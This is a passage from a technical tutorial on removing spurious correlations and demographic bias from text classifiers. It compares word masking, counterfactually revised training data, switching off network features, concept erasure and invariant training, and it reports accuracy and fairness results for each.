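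Fading is therefore an unlikely explanation for a preference that survives a normal, short training run. Serrano and colleagues trained RoBERTa for 15 passes over the data, so fading may have played some part in their results. Dropping examples still worked after long training in Byrd and Lipton's image experiments.

### Masking related words

If deleting "she" fails because "husband" remains, the obvious next step is to remove "husband" too. Panda and colleagues' method, D-BIAS, finds such words by comparing how often each word occurs with an identity term and how often it would do so by chance:

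association = ln[p(both) / (p(word) × p(term))] / −ln p(both)

The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 biographies contain "oil", 400 contain "canvas", and 360 contain both. The association is ln(0.36/0.24) / −ln(0.36), or about 0.40. During fine-tuning, D-BIAS masks the identity terms and every word whose association with any of them is above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold by checking accuracy on validation texts.

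The table shows results for BERT on the occupation biographies and on artificial sentences containing identity terms. The gender gap combines the differences between men and women across all occupations.

| Masked during fine-tuning | Accuracy on biographies | Gender gap | Harmless sentences labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.0% | 14.5 points | 7.3% |
| Identity terms | 85.9% | 10.3 points | 7.7% |
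| 30% of words at random | 85.4% | 11.0 points | 7.7% |
| Identity terms and related words | 84.4% | 8.8 points | 1.8% |

Masking identity terms alone reduced the gender gap only slightly more than masking random words, and it did not help with toxicity. Kennedy and colleagues had more success deleting identity terms from hate speech data, perhaps because they deleted them from all the texts, not only the training data.

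D-BIAS worked much better on toxicity, but the words it masks can be useful for the task. The masked words most associated with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments included "sucks" and "racist", which help to identify real abuse. On real comments, averaged across identity groups, D-BIAS cut the rate of false alarms from 3.6% to 1.7%, while accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.8%.

The developer has to supply the identity terms, but the method finds the related words automatically. It can miss a word that people use in place of an identity term, because the two may rarely occur together. It also handles only single words.

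### Revising texts by hand

Another approach keeps the unwanted feature in the data but stops it from predicting the label. Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, making only the necessary changes. The data then included both versions of each review, so unchanged words such as "romantic" or "horror" occurred equally often with both labels, as did every combination of unchanged words. Reweighting the data to balance single words doesn't ensure that their combinations are balanced.

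A support vector machine trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews got 85.1% of ordinary test reviews right but only 54.3% of revised ones. When half of the training reviews were revised versions, it got 83.7% of the ordinary reviews and 87.3% of the revised ones right. Including revised reviews also raised BERT's accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, compared with training on the same number of ordinary reviews. Workers took about five minutes to revise each film review, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

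The workers only needed to know what the labels meant, not which features were spurious. But their edits determine which features a classifier learns to use. If editors always turn a shortlisted painter into a rejected one by deleting prizes, the exhibition record is the same in both versions, and the classifier learns to ignore it.

Joshi and He (2021) analysed this problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using a linear model where the useful and spurious features start out equally strong. Adding revised examples made the model worse if the edited features carried less than about 77% of the useful signal.

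Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 revised versions, using one kind of edit at a time. When the edits only inserted words, the model was 79.3% accurate on test pairs edited the same way, compared with 74.9% after training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. But its accuracy on pairs with added or removed negations fell from 69.3% to 55.0%. Including more kinds of edits in the same amount of data improved accuracy on a different dataset. They also found that the revised pairs strengthened SNLI's existing skews in negation and word overlap, because editors also have habits in how they change sentences.

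Revised texts may not be worth the effort for sentence pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that they had no advantage over a similar number of ordinary new pairs. The evidence is better for film reviews. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes, and training with these versions gave better results in some settings than training with the human revisions.

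### Switching off features inside the network

A developer who can't name the unwanted feature in advance may still recognise it inside the network. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained small networks whose last layer used only 30 features. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers chose the label the cloud suggested, or said it could be either. If most of them disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the last layer.

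For a network that distinguished surgeons from nurses, the researchers used the workers' answers to switch off about 11 of the 30 features. The false-positive rates for men and women had differed from the overall rate by a combined 0.250, and this fell to 0.163. The same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. For a network trained on the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, switching off about 14 features lowered the F1 score from 0.853 to 0.828 on ordinary test messages but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages.

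The method made gender bias worse in abusive language detection. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because the phrases were abusive. When one annotator switched off every feature involving gender (an average of 18 out of 30), three of the four bias measures improved and the fourth barely changed. F1 fell by four points on the original dataset and one point on another.

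FIND requires a network small enough to inspect and people who can recognise a bad feature. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, and a single one can respond to several unrelated patterns. Sparse autoencoders and the SHIFT procedure first separate these patterns, but someone still has to judge them.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes information from the list of numbers that a network produces for a text. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a preference much like the one for members of the artists' association. The classifiers in that paper predicted whether people on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange would find an answer helpful. How well they recognised helpful or unhelpful answers depended on the kind of user who wrote them, for example on the user's reputation score.

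The standard version of the method looks for the directions in the network's output that vary most closely with a marked attribute. Shao and colleagues used the descriptions that users write about themselves instead. With x for the network's output on an answer and h for its output on the author's description, the method calculates

Ω = average of x hᵀ

It then finds the k directions in x that are most strongly related to h, collects them in a matrix U, and removes them:

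new x = (I − U Uᵀ) x

The table shows results averaged over BERT and two larger language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The gap is the difference in accuracy between answers by users with high and low reputations, combined over helpful and unhelpful answers.

| Site | Original gap | Gap after erasing with reputation labels | Gap after erasing with descriptions | Original accuracy | Accuracy after erasing with descriptions |
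|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 8.6 points | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Mathematics | 11.8 points | 1.8 | 1.7 | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Super User | 8.8 points | 3.9 | 3.2 | 71.1% | 70.1% |
| English | 9.8 points | 4.9 | 4.9 | 63.5% | 61.5% |

Removing random directions had little effect on the gaps, so the choice of directions matters. Erasure was less reliable for other attributes. On Stack Overflow, for instance, the gender gap rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points after erasure.

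The researchers balanced the helpfulness labels and roughly balanced reputation, but for these results they did not balance the two together. The experiment therefore shows that erasure can reduce a gap, but not that it succeeds where fully balancing the groups fails.

The method can erase an attribute without labels for it, but it needs descriptions that reveal the attribute, and a developer needs some labels to check the result. It can also remove useful information. Suppose a painter's representation is (3, 1), where the first number represents exhibitions and the second represents oil. If oil painters also exhibit more, the direction most related to oil might be (0.6, 0.8). Erasing it would reduce the exhibition value from 3 to 1.44.

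### Training on several sources

Invariant training looks for features that predict the label equally well in different sources of data. Suppose two archives contain equal numbers of oil painters, and the jury shortlisted 90% of them in one archive and 60% in the other. A model that uses only the medium learns the average, 75%, which corresponds to a score of ln 3, or 1.10. That prediction is too low for the first archive and too high for the second. Invariant training penalises this disagreement:

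total loss = Σ over sources [loss + λ × (gradient of the loss with respect to the scale of the scores)²]

For the oil painters, the gradient is the score multiplied by the difference between the predicted and actual shares. This is 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.90) = −0.165 in the first archive and +0.165 in the second. The penalty squares each gradient so that the two don't cancel. A score of zero would give no penalty, so a large λ pushes the weight for oil towards zero. A feature whose relation to the label is the same in both archives can keep its weight.

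*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports nine tests in which a spurious feature was more strongly linked to the label in one training source than in the other, and the link reversed in the test data. Invariant training was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate, because the spurious feature still helped predict the label there.

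The experimenters also tested it on ten pairs of occupations from the online biographies. Gender matched the occupation's majority in 99% of biographies in one source and 80% in the other, and the pattern was reversed in the test data. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, which is still worse than guessing.

In a test that planted actors' names in film reviews, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 57% to 67% on reviews with a misleading name but lowered it from 76% to 72% on reviews with no name. Real names carry associations from pretraining, so they are harder to ignore than a meaningless token.

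The developer doesn't have to name the spurious feature, but needs at least two data sources in which the feature's link to the label differs in strength. If the link is equally strong in every source, the method can't detect it. Earlier studies that used naturally occurring sources, such as the genres in MNLI, found little benefit. All the new results come from training a single linear layer on top of an unchanged DistilBERT, so they don't show the effect of training the whole network.

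### When to try resampling first

Resampling is the better first choice when the developer can name one or a few unwanted features and mark them easily, the labels are correct, and changing those features would not change the correct label. The smallest group also needs enough varied examples. No study gives a general minimum, but 12,731 comments were enough for a large improvement on CivilComments, while 13 pairs containing "nobody" give a model very little to learn from.

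In these conditions, resampling has practical advantages over the other remedies. It leaves the wording of the texts unchanged, requires no access to the network's internals, and lets the developer check the new proportions before training.

When one of the conditions fails, what to try instead depends on why it failed. New or carefully revised texts can enlarge a group that is too small. Masking related words is worth testing when the preference depends on many words that stand in for a known identity. If the developer doesn't know the feature but has data from several sources, invariant training may help. Erasure is an option when retraining the whole network takes too much compute.

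Suppose the developer subsamples the painters to 80 biographies per group, but swapping "oil" for "watercolour" still changes the predictions. Before trying a more complicated method, the developer should look for phrases that remain skewed, such as "oil on copper", and check how varied the biographies of the 80 shortlisted watercolourists are.
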